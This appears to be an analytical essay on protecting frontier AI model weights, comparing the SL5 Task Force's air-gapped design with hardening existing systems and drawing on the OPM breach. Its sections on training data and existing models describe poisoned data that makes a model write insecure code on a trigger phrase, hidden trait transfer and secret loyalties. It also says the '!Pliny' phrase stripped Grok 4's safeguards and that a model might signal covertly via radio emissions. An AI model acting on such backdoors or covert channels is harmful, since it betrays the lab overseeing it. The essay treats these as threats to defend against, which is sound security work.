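| 10 kilobytes | 3.2 years | 1,700 words |
| 1 kilobyte | 32 years | 170 words |

A limit of 10 kilobytes a second would let a research team get more text out of the enclave than it could read, but would be too low to run a popular public service. The lab can fit more useful information within the limit by sending out summaries instead of raw results, or by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

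The times in the table assume that the intruder copies the model at full size through one enclave. If he could compress it to a quarter of its size without ruining it, 3.2 years would become about nine and a half months. If the lab also kept copies in four enclaves, each with its own limit, an intruder in all four could take a different quarter of the compressed model from each and finish in about ten weeks. A lab should therefore set one limit for all its enclaves combined, and assume that the intruder will accept a slightly worse model. In practice, competing with legitimate traffic would also slow him down.

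Data that leaves an enclave is still behind the air gap, so the intruder would need a second route out, such as a drive in an employee's pocket. The air gap matters most for small secrets, because they can leave the enclave quickly. A page explaining a new training method is about three kilobytes and would leave in a third of a second.

The cap would be a serious problem for labs that train one model in several data centers at once. Each site calculates changes to the model's weights and exchanges them with the other sites, often every few seconds or minutes. A full set of changes can be about as large as the model itself. At 10 kilobytes a second, a single exchange that large would take about three years.

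The Task Force requires any data over the limit to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. A courier who carries one terabyte a day moves about 12 megabytes a second on average, over a thousand times the 10-kilobyte limit. But a training run that can exchange changes only once a day has to work very differently from today's. Thiergart and colleagues offer such training as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and concede that training across sites may not be feasible. A lab could avoid the problem by putting all the chips for one run in one building, if it could get enough electricity there.

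### Shielded buildings and paired staff

The buildings follow US government rules for SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), the sealed rooms where officials handle classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, without windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through two interlocking doors, which keep anyone from following them in. Nobody may use wireless devices, cameras or microphones inside, a rule that would have made it harder to hide a recorder like the one OpenAI found in its office.

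Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that someone outside can sometimes decode, so the rooms need shielding and a filtered power supply. The racks that hold the weights need a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model might even use such signals to communicate secretly with the outside.

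The US government accredits its own SCIFs. In the Task Force's version, the lab's chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the facility. The group lists it as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. An executive under pressure to open a site on time would have a conflict of interest.

The Task Force sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Two people, including at least one from the highest level, must also approve critical operations on the weights.

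### People and credentials

The environment described so far is empty. To do any work there, the lab has to bring in people, code, data and models from its old environment, which it no longer trusts. Under the clean-source rule, each of these needs its own check.

Credentials are the easiest channel to close, because the lab can leave them all behind and issue new accounts, certificates and hardware keys. The main risk is that if employees can request new accounts through the old email or login system, an intruder who controls that system can too. The lab would do better to enroll people in person and check their identity documents, which can close this channel almost completely if done carefully.

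People are much harder to check, and the Task Force relies mainly on vetting. Staff fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and the lab checks it against sources a private company can lawfully use. At the two highest levels, investigators also interview the employee and their references. The lab repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months, most often for those with the most access. People with more access must also report foreign contacts and travel, and those at the highest level accept limits on their later jobs.

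Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited and that labs may need help from the government. A company can't search intelligence files to see whether a foreign service has approached an applicant. But ordinary government clearances don't suit the labs well. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said that the clearance process is too slow for the AI industry and that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, perhaps including people the labs could not replace. She also thought that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programs do would reduce the labs' productivity too much.

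The two-person rule offers some protection against people whom vetting misses. If 2 of the 200 staff at the highest level work for a foreign service, a person chosen at random has a 1 in 100 chance of being an agent, but the chance that a random pair are both agents is about 1 in 20,000. Real pairs aren't random, because two agents could arrange to share a shift, so the lab should keep changing who works together. One agent may also be enough if the other person approves requests without reading them.

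### Source code and outside software

A leading lab can have up to billions of lines of code, according to Nevo in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Someone who got into the old repository could have hidden a backdoor anywhere in it, and no team can carefully read that much code.

The best protection is to bring in much less software. The Task Force wants enclaves to contain only the minimum necessary, and in 2025 Thiergart called for a radically simpler set of training programs, though she presented it as an unsolved engineering problem. A lab could rewrite or closely review the small part of its code that handles the weights, and run the rest only on confined machines in the outer network. Careful reviewers would probably catch a clumsy change, but they might well miss a backdoor that looks like an ordinary programming mistake.

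Labs also depend on software written elsewhere, from operating systems to small libraries that unpack files. If a lab copies its stored versions into the new environment, it may bring in an intruder's changes. It can instead get new copies from the publishers and compare them with reproducible builds made on unrelated machines. That would expose tampering at the lab, but not a backdoor in the publisher's source code.

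The lab would also have to keep importing security updates for as long as the environment exists. Any update might contain malicious code, but skipping one leaves a known flaw unfixed. An air gap keeps most attackers from reaching the flaw, so the lab can usually wait a few weeks to see whether anyone else finds a problem with the update.

### What machine-checked proofs can show

Reviewers and tests can miss a flaw, but a mathematical proof about a program can cover every possible input. Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years, and verifying the CompCert compiler took about three.

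AI has made formal verification much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem.

1. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes.
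2. It turned each test into a precise statement that the program never crashes or misuses memory.
3. Claude had to prove this for every input under 64 megabytes, not just the ones that the tests had tried.
4. A separate program, called a proof checker, confirmed every step.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 per program, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

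A lab doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that the checker rejects any invalid proof and is small enough for people to verify. This would help a lab that suspects an intruder has altered its models, because an altered model could write bad code but would have great difficulty getting a false proof past the checker. The model might still suggest a misleading statement to prove, so people have to read the statements. Because these proofs cover the compiled machine code, the lab doesn't have to assume that its compiler worked correctly.

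However, the guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they apply to particular entry points into the libraries and to a mathematical model of the chip and of Linux. The programs do one thing at a time, whereas training software coordinates thousands of chips. They also run on RISC-V, a chip design that few data centers use for their main computers. This last limit may not matter for long, because on October 30, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented the first published proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the most common design for servers.

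A more basic limit is that a program can have a backdoor and never crash. Thompson's altered login program worked normally but also accepted a secret password. A proof that it never crashed could have been correct without revealing the backdoor. To rule out a backdoor like this, the lab would have to think to specify that nobody can get in without a valid password, and then prove it.

Claude did prove something stronger about the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, by showing that the code follows the published specification. Compression has a clear specification, but somebody would have to write one for most of a lab's research code. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

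In a fresh environment, proofs would probably help most with the small programs at its boundary, such as those that open imported files or check signatures. An intruder can attack these programs with a specially made file, and their jobs are simple enough to specify. Proving all of a lab's old code correct would take too long to be useful.

### Training data

An intruder in the old environment could have added examples to the lab's stored training data. Banerjee points out that internal access would also let the intruder study the lab's filters and write examples that pass them. The examples might teach a model to behave normally until it sees a certain phrase, then write insecure code. Anthropic's researchers have shown that such behavior can survive later safety training.

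Some of this can happen without a break-in, because labs collect much of their data from the public web. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator has posted many prompts that get around models' safeguards. xAI trained its Grok 4 model on data full of them, and afterwards typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove its safeguards. Banerjee has seen no evidence that Pliny planned this, but a state could do the same deliberately.

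The Task Force requires all outside data to go into a separate staging area first. Software screens it for hostile content, and people review some or all of what the software flags. The lab records which version of the software checked each batch, so it can recheck the batch when detection improves.

Thiergart and colleagues call the best available measures "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and say that a full solution needs research breakthroughs. Reviewers mainly look at what the software flags, so an example that fools it will probably never reach them.

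Old records can help a little. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the lab stored hashes of its datasets where the intruder could not reach them, it can show that the data has not changed since then, but not that the data was clean at the time. Banerjee also suggests running the whole training set through the finished model to see which examples trigger bad behavior. This would be expensive, require a complete and untampered copy of the data, and probably find only the kinds of behavior the lab was looking for.

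### Existing models

A lab would want to bring in its current models to write code, generate training data and run experiments. If an intruder has altered one of these models, that model could keep adding flaws to the new environment even after the intruder has lost access.

Data from an altered model can be dangerous even when it looks harmless. Banerjee describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers told a model to prefer owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. No reviewer would have found anything about owls in the data. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model, so a lab could avoid it by not training a model on the output of another model with the same base.

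Banerjee worries most about a model with a secret loyalty, which would work for an attacker in many situations without a trigger and could pass the loyalty on to models it helped build. He is fairly uncertain how feasible this is. Attackers would have to be able to instill a loyalty reliably while defenders remained unable to detect it.

If a lab kept signed records of how it trained a model and regularly compared the model's weights against a stored hash, it would detect someone swapping in a different version, but not tampering from before the records began. IAPS's *AI Integrity* lists four broader defenses: securing the systems that build and run models, auditing the data, testing and examining the finished model, and monitoring it in use to limit the harm it can do. IAPS considers all four significantly underdeveloped.

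The safest option would be to train a new model in the fresh environment without using any output from the old ones. This would take months of computing, and researchers would have to work without their best AI assistants in the meantime. A less disruptive option is to keep the old models on confined machines in the outer network and treat their code like work from an unknown contractor. That limits the damage if a model is compromised, but the lab still wouldn't know whether one is.

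### Chips and firmware

Replacing office computers would get rid of any altered firmware in the old ones. AI chips cost far more, so a lab would be tempted to move the ones it already has into the new environment. The Task Force's requirements would mostly rule this out, because current chips don't meet them.

The draft requires an AI chip to protect itself from the computer it is plugged into. The chip must be able to keep that computer from reading its memory, encrypt everything it sends to other chips, and prove which firmware it is running. It must also resist attacks by someone with physical access. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected part of the host computer's processor for some of these protections. Commercial designs generally assume that nobody will attack the chip physically.

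New chips can arrive already compromised. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who changes a chip during manufacturing could install a backdoor that bypasses every other defense. They recommend testing a sample of the AI chips before accepting them and physically inspecting critical hardware, for example with X-rays.

Testing a sample of chips can easily miss a small attack. Suppose an intruder has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, and the lab examines 200 at random. Even if the examination never overlooks a change, the lab has only about an 18% chance of finding an altered chip. If the intruder changed the design itself, every chip would have the same backdoor, and comparing the chips with each other would not reveal it. Buying from several suppliers would reduce the risk, but only a few companies make leading AI chips.

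### Lead times and cost

The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The six months covers only the final step, so the lab would need shielded buildings, vetted staff and suitable chips before it begins. Chip makers need years to develop the security features and must include them before finalizing a design, so labs should be asking for them now.

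The dates may still be too late for the Task Force's main case. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. In its project overview, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force considers it likely that labs will automate AI research before they reach SL5 if things go on as they are.

The draft has no cost estimate, but Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, gives a rough one in his essay. He proposes a two-to-three-year national sprint, with the White House coordinating government departments and intelligence agencies. They would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and whether any existing site could be converted. Then they would build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't do the main training. A pilot site could also house a model in an emergency, if the model turned out after training to need much better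 protection.

The last stage would be full-scale facilities, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo doubts that companies would pay for this themselves, partly because a company suffers only some of the harm when someone steals or sabotages its model.

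Some of the necessary technology isn't ready, so money alone would not be enough. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research what mattered most. Their top ten priorities include protecting weights while chips are using them, building tamper-proof hardware to hold the weights, and proving that a system can't leak them. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that would benefit from this spending, but Thiergart and colleagues found similar gaps.

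### Secure AI facilities in 2026

No leading AI lab appears to have announced its own SL5 facility, but US agencies and their suppliers are setting up isolated AI and cloud systems with some of the same features.

In June, the NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced a cloud for secret nuclear data that it built with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reported the same month that Amazon was offering a similar service to companies that do classified work. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agencies can also use Palantir's software to train NVIDIA's open models on isolated systems and keep the resulting weights.

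The project that comes closest to what a lab would need is a July plan by CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the largest labs, to put its platform inside shielded buildings (SCIFs) for US intelligence and defense agencies. Constantin (2026) explains in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the contractor Leidos will handle accreditation and security design. If the project works, labs would have a supplier that knows both their usual computing platform and the rules for SCIFs.

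These systems mainly protect the government's own data while its staff use AI. The starting weights of NVIDIA's open models are already public, so they don't need protection from theft. None of the projects appears intended for training a lab's newest model, which would require far more chips and create the problem of sharing data between sites.

### How the design differs from BeyondCorp

Google removed the privileges that came with being on its large network and let its employees work from anywhere, while the Task Force puts a strong boundary around a small area and requires people to come inside it.

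| | BeyondCorp | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Employees reach applications over it | None |
| Being on the internal network | Earns no trust | Necessary, but not enough |
| Devices and software | Several hundred thousand devices running many programs | Far fewer devices, with only signed programs in the enclaves |
| An intruder on an employee's computer | Can use that employee's access from outside | Has no direct connection to the outside |
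| Effect on daily work | Makes remote work easier | Makes most work slower |

The SL5 boundary resembles the perimeter model, except that the Task Force's design keeps checking what is inside it. The chips in an enclave identify each other before they exchange data, and they don't even trust their own host computers. In that respect, the design takes zero trust further than Google did.

A lab could use both designs. Email, recruitment and ordinary office work would stay on the internet behind an access proxy, while the weights and the most sensitive research would move to an air-gapped network. On that network, the lab could check the user and device for every request, as BeyondCorp does, so that access to one project didn't give access to all the others.

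The old and new networks would need separate logins, device inventories and certificate authorities. If the old inventory could add a laptop to the new network, anyone who controlled that inventory could get into both. Researchers would also need two computers, and could not search the web for an error message on the one they used for sensitive work. Unlike BeyondCorp, which saved employees time, an air-gapped network would slow researchers down, and the lab would have to keep it in place despite years of complaints.

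The models a lab sells would be the hardest to place. Customers reach them over the internet, and an enclave with a tight cap on outgoing data could not send out enough answers for a popular service. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all under SL5. A lab might keep its newest model behind the air gap for research and copy it to ordinary data centers when it decides to sell it, but the model's weights would then be only as safe as those data centers.

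## Should an AI lab build a fresh environment or harden the one it has?

A lab that can afford it should probably harden its existing systems now, build a small fresh environment alongside them, and train its next model only in the new one. If it only hardens, it has to trust that it found every attacker's foothold. Building takes years, and without hardening, today's models would stay exposed during that time. One US government agency ran into trouble with both approaches within about two years.

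### An agency that tried both

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the US government's personnel records, including background investigations of people who need security clearances. In March 2014 a federal security team told OPM that someone was copying data from its network. OPM watched the intruder for two months, until he installed software that recorded what several database administrators typed. On May 27 it carried out a planned eviction it called the "Big Bang".

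The eviction removed the intruder OPM had been watching, but OPM hadn't noticed a second one, who had logged in on May 7 with a contractor's credentials and installed a backdoor. He copied the background investigations that summer, 4.2 million personnel records in December, and fingerprints the following March. OPM found no sign of him until April 2015. This account comes from the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), as Krebs on Security (2016) summarized it. The committee concluded that two-factor login for remote access, which OPM adopted only in early 2015, would have cut the intruder off.

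By then OPM was already planning to leave its old network. *Flash Audit Alert*, by the agency's inspector general (McFarland, 2015), explains that OPM first set out to harden the network, then decided partway through that a completely new environment would be more effective. OPM called it the Shell. Programmers had to rebuild each application to meet the new security rules before it could move there.

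OPM expected the move to take 18 to 24 months. McFarland thought this far too optimistic, because OPM had earlier needed two years and more than $30 million to move one financial application, and it was still working out which applications it had. The $93 million estimate for hardening the old network and setting up the new one left out the cost of moving the applications. He warned that OPM might end up running both environments indefinitely, with too few people and too little money to secure either.

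A year later, acting inspector general Vint found in *Second Interim Status Report* (2016) that OPM had never formally compared the Shell with the alternatives. OPM planned to spend only 20 to 25% of the project's IT budget on modernizing and moving applications, and the rest on running and securing the old and new environments side by side.

That same month, the contractor building the Shell suddenly went out of business. OPM abandoned the project and shut down both new data centers, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Fiscal Year 2017 IT Modernization Expenditure Plan* (2018). But it reused many of the Shell's security tools in the old network.

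In April 2015 OPM stopped the formal security reviews that approve systems for use on its old network, because it expected to move those systems soon. The inspector general called this an "extreme risk", and two years later the lapse was still harming the agency, according to FCW's *OPM's IT authorization process a 'material weakness,' IG says* (2017).

OPM had aging mainframes, a tight budget and six chief information officers in less than three years, so a rich AI lab with modern software would probably manage a move better. But the lab would also have to run two environments at once, and it would be just as tempted to neglect the one it planned to leave.

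### The case for building afresh

The best reason to build a fresh environment is that the lab doesn't have to find the footholds attackers have in the old one. A backdoor on an old server is no threat to a network that never connects to that server. OPM's "Big Bang" failed because it depended on knowing about every intruder. A fresh environment would have cut off the second intruder's backdoor without anyone finding it, as long as OPM didn't also bring over the contractor's password.

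A small system is also easier to check. The lab could review its code and list every machine, account and connection. An unexpected login would stand out more among 50 users than among several thousand.

The third argument is that security added late is weak. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a Gladstone AI report written after interviews with more than 100 specialists, argues for building a new data center for a possible national AI project because "security can't be bolted on later". Its strongest examples are physical. Protection against leaking radio signals depends partly on how far ventilation ducts are from sensitive equipment, which is hard to change in a finished building. Chip designers also have to settle security features years before a chip ships.

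One expert said that even RAND's level 4 would take labs at least a year and a half to two years and a massive investment. He thought moving from level 4 to level 5 would almost certainly require new facilities. Twenty months later, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still at or just below level 3.

Most of Gladstone's sources are anonymous, and the public version has long redactions, so outsiders can't check many of its technical claims. The argument is still convincing for buildings and chips, but it is weaker for software. Google put an access proxy in front of applications it already had, and changed its login tokens while people kept using its services. Gladstone's argument therefore supports a new data center more strongly than a new office network.

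A defender of hardening can reply that a new data center filled with ordinary servers would have some of the same hardware weaknesses as the old one. Harris and Harris point to the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server even when the server is off and has privileged access to its hardware. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of these chips. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense was to control the whole supply chain, starting with the mines. No lab can do that, but one that buys fewer machines can at least inspect each of them more carefully.

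### The case for hardening

Hardening protects the models a lab has now. The lab can limit outgoing data or remove old accounts long before it could open a new building, and each step helps even if the rest of the program runs late.

A lab may be able to fix some serious weaknesses without building a new environment. An anonymous former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let someone inside the company copy its most valuable model out unnoticed. He said that security staff and managers knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have fixed the flaws since. If he was right, the company needed managers who would act on the warning far more than it needed a new data center.

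In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared AI labs with secretive trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could explain their most valuable methods to a competitor in an hour. He thought similar practices would help the labs a lot against ordinary economic espionage. He also reported one security expert's view that even after a crash security program at a private company, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority. Hardening may therefore be enough against many attackers but not against China, the one that worries the labs most.

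Hardening can also disrupt research less, because the lab can introduce it gradually. Aschenbrenner argued that labs would lose less time by tightening security step by step than by imposing extreme measures in a crisis. If a lab finds early on that people can't do sensitive work from home, it has time to open another secure office near where they live. In an emergency it would probably ban working from home, and some people might quit.

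A new environment may also be insecure because nobody knows it well. Few people have used its tools, so fewer of their flaws have been found. Its security staff don't yet know what normal activity looks like, a problem Google had with its new alarms in 2009.

Frustrated researchers could do even more damage, because someone who waits three days for permission to run an experiment may run it on the old network instead. If enough people do this, the new environment will protect little of the lab's valuable work. Google had trouble with exceptions even though BeyondCorp made most people's work easier, and an air-gapped network would make work harder.

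Harris and Harris want labs and the government to reduce the loss of speed by investing in tools that make secure work more convenient, and they think the first usable versions could be ready within a year. They also suggest having skilled attackers try to break into a single AI chip, or a group of eight with a simulated network, before anyone builds at full scale. This would find technical flaws cheaply. The lab would also need a small team to do its real work in the system for a few months to find out whether researchers will put up with it.

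The bigger problem with hardening is that the lab can't tell when it has succeeded. In May 2014, OPM was confident that it had removed the intruder. It had removed the one it knew about, but another was still in its network.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how the tradeoff works, not estimates for any real lab.

Suppose an intruder has five footholds in the old environment, and hardening has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

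Suppose the lab builds a fresh environment instead, and brings in people, credentials, code, data, models and hardware. If each of these six categories has an independent 3% chance of carrying in something harmful, the fresh environment has a 0.97⁶, or 83%, chance of being clean.

But building a fresh environment takes longer than hardening the existing one. If there is a 2% chance each month that someone steals the lab's current model before the work is finished, the chance of theft is 38% (1 − 0.98²⁴) over a 24-month build and 11% over six months of hardening.

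To compare the two courses, we can calculate the chance that nobody steals the current model during the work and that the environment is clean at the end. For hardening this is 0.89 × 0.59, or 52%. For building afresh it is 0.62 × 0.83, or 51%. The two are practically tied, so changing a single assumption can decide the ranking:

| Change to the assumptions | Hardening | Fresh environment |
|---|---|---|
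| None | 52% | 51% |
| The intruder has ten footholds | 31% | 51% |
| Hardening finds each foothold 95% of the time | 69% | 51% |
| Each import channel has a 10% risk | 52% | 33% |
| The build takes 12 months | 52% | 65% |
| The build takes 36 months | 52% | 40% |
| The monthly theft risk is 1% | 56% | 65% |
| The monthly theft risk is 4% | 46% | 31% |

The choice depends heavily on how well the lab can check what it imports. If the risk per channel is above about 8.4%, the fresh environment is less likely to be clean than the hardened one, even if the lab could build it overnight. For training data and existing models, 3% may be much too low, because nobody can yet check either reliably.

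The ranking also depends on which model the lab most wants to protect. The table counts the theft of today's model as equally bad as an attacker gaining a foothold near the next one. If a much more valuable model is coming in two years, having a clean place to train it matters more, which favors building. The case for hardening is stronger if today's model is already dangerous in the wrong hands, because security over the next six months then matters more.

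### Why independence is doubtful

The calculation assumes that the chance of finding one foothold doesn't depend on whether the others are found. In practice, the same investigators use the same logs to look for all of them. They may find all five if the logs are good, or none if the intruder has learned to avoid being logged.

An average of 90% can hide this difference. Suppose that 80% of intruders are careless, and the lab finds each of their footholds 99% of the time. The other 20% are skilled, and it finds each of theirs only 54% of the time. The average is still 90%, and the overall chance of a complete eviction rises to 77%, but the chance against a skilled intruder is less than 5%. A lab worried about a state intelligence service should use the figure for skilled intruders.

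The risks in the import channels are probably linked too. An intruder who spent years in the old network may have altered both the code and the training data, and may know which employees to recruit. The labs with the most reason to leave their old environment could therefore be the most likely to contaminate the new one. Rushing checks to meet a deadline would also raise the risk in all six channels.

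The monthly theft risk is unlikely to stay constant either. An intruder who learns the lab is about to move may copy everything while he still can, and hardening should lower the risk gradually rather than all at once in the sixth month.

Finally, a clean environment can be attacked again. The 17% and 41% chances of failure also aren't quite comparable, because a missed foothold is probably more dangerous in an ordinary network with internet access than in an air-gapped enclave. An intruder who has altered code inside the enclave still has to get a terabyte of weights past a limit on outgoing data, so a contaminated enclave may still protect them.

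### Harden now, and train the next model somewhere new

The middle course avoids having to bet on one set of assumptions:

1. Harden the existing environment immediately, starting with the systems that hold weights and those that control logins.
2. Build a small fresh core in parallel, with its own accounts and administrators.
3. Test the core with a small research team, and pay outside attackers to try to break in.
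4. Train the next major model only in the core, and keep its weights there for as long as possible.

The same invented numbers show why doing both is attractive. Suppose hardening ends the theft risk if it succeeds, but leaves it at 2% a month if it misses a foothold. If the lab does both, the chance that someone steals today's model over 24 months is about 22%, compared with 38% if it only builds. The next model has a 17% chance of starting in a contaminated environment, compared with 41% if the lab only hardens.

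Doing both would stretch the lab's staff. Suppose they find each foothold only 80% of the time, and the risk in each import channel rises to 5%. The chance of losing today's model then rises to 30%, and the chance that the core is contaminated to 26%. The lab is still less likely to lose today's model than if it only built a fresh environment, and less likely to have a contaminated core than if it only hardened the old one. If the lab had so few security staff that the results were much worse, it should finish hardening first.

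OPM's experience is the main reason for caution. Its Shell was supposed to replace everything, so it would have been fully useful only after OPM had rebuilt a huge number of old applications. A lab's core, by contrast, needs to support only one training project, so the lab would have somewhere secure to train or store a model even if the plan went no further. The lab should keep separate budgets and teams for the two environments, and continue security reviews in the old one for as long as anyone uses it.

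A government could share some of the cost. In his essay for the think tank IFP, Nevo proposes that government pilot sites run sensitive AI work for public agencies while engineers test the security measures. The sites would then be useful even before a lab urgently needed one. He also wants government teams to attack important AI systems every quarter, including with an employee's credentials. Such tests would be useful in a lab's new and existing environments, and would show whether hardening had made a difference.

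#### Why a new training run is a good time to move

Before training starts, the new model has no weights to steal or alter. The lab is probably bringing in new chips, revising its training code and preparing data anyway, so it can check these as they arrive. If it moves to a new environment halfway through training, it has to bring partly trained weights that someone may already have copied or changed.

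Moving a finished model to a fresh environment can prevent later thefts, but a copy that was already stolen keeps working even if the lab deletes its own, unlike a stolen password, which a company can cancel. Harris and Harris write that a lab whose model is stolen during development immediately loses any lead it had from the model's initial training. The lab may keep some advantage if it has more chips than the thief, because it can run the same model longer on each problem. A stolen model becomes less valuable as better ones appear, provided the thief can't steal those too.

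A lab should start protecting its research ideas before the training run, because it develops many of a model's most important methods months or years earlier. Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets need strong protection years before the weights do. He guessed that only dozens of people need to know the details of a given breakthrough. Those people should move into the core first, even if the chips for the main run haven't arrived. Harris and Harris advise assuming that China already has the American labs' current algorithmic secrets, but they don't see this as a reason to give up on protecting new ones.

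A single core would also be an obvious target for sabotage. Former special forces operators told Harris and Harris that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data center, and its security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. An enemy might do this to force a lab to move its work somewhere less secure. The lab should therefore have a second secure site, or decide in advance to pause the project rather than move it back to the old network.

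### How AI changes the choice

AI is making it much faster to find flaws in software, as Claude's work on open-source libraries showed. A lab can use the same methods on its old code, including parts that nobody has looked at for years. Attackers can use them on the lab's code too, especially if they have already stolen it.

Fixing a flaw is slow because someone has to confirm that it is real, check that the fix doesn't break anything, and install the fix on every affected machine. Replacing old systems and permissions takes even longer, as Microsoft's unfinished security program shows. Nevo expects attackers to benefit from new AI tools first, because they can use the tools right away on existing flaws while defenders wait for evaluations and approvals.

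This favors a small environment. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a month in a lab's old systems and the staff can fix 200. The backlog grows by 800 a month, and an attacker may need only one of those flaws. If the small environment has a fiftieth as much software and a similar density of flaws, the same methods would find about 20 a month, and the staff could fix them all.

AI could also make hardening more thorough by searching logs for traces of an intruder. If it raised the chance of finding each foothold from 90% to 98%, the chance of finding all five would rise from 59% to 90%. Claude's success at finding bugs doesn't show that this is possible, because a stolen password that still works isn't a bug. AI also can't search logs that the company never kept.

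Better AI attackers would increase the monthly risk of theft, which would make a long delay before hardening more dangerous. AI could also shorten the build by writing a minimal set of training programs and proving some of their properties. The time saved would be limited, because the lab would still have to wait for its building, electricity and chips.

### How far Google's case transfers

Google could survive the theft of its code. The intruders may have learned a lot about its login system, but they couldn't run a rival Google without its data centers, data and users. Google could also make what they had learned less useful by changing the code and replacing the keys. A lab can't change the copy of a model that someone has stolen, and the thief can run it without the lab's data or users.

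Google could therefore accept a design that limits the damage from each break-in. BeyondCorp might restrict an intruder to what one engineer can open, which would be a good result for a company with thousands of engineers and many separate secrets. At an AI lab, the same result would be terrible if that engineer could open the model weights.

Google also had much more time. A lab that began now and took as long as Google did would finish between 2035 and 2039, years after OpenAI expects to have automated researchers. The lab may train many generations of models before it finishes, and the early ones could be worth stealing.

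Google could also build on production systems it believed were clean, in data centers it owned. Labs that rent their computing can't inspect or rebuild all of it themselves.

A lab could probably convert its office network in much less than a decade, because it has far fewer employees and devices than Google and can buy much of what Google had to build.

Google's second employee network is also a partial precedent for a parallel core. It had strict rules from the start, but it shared servers with the old network, and a lab's core would need its own servers.
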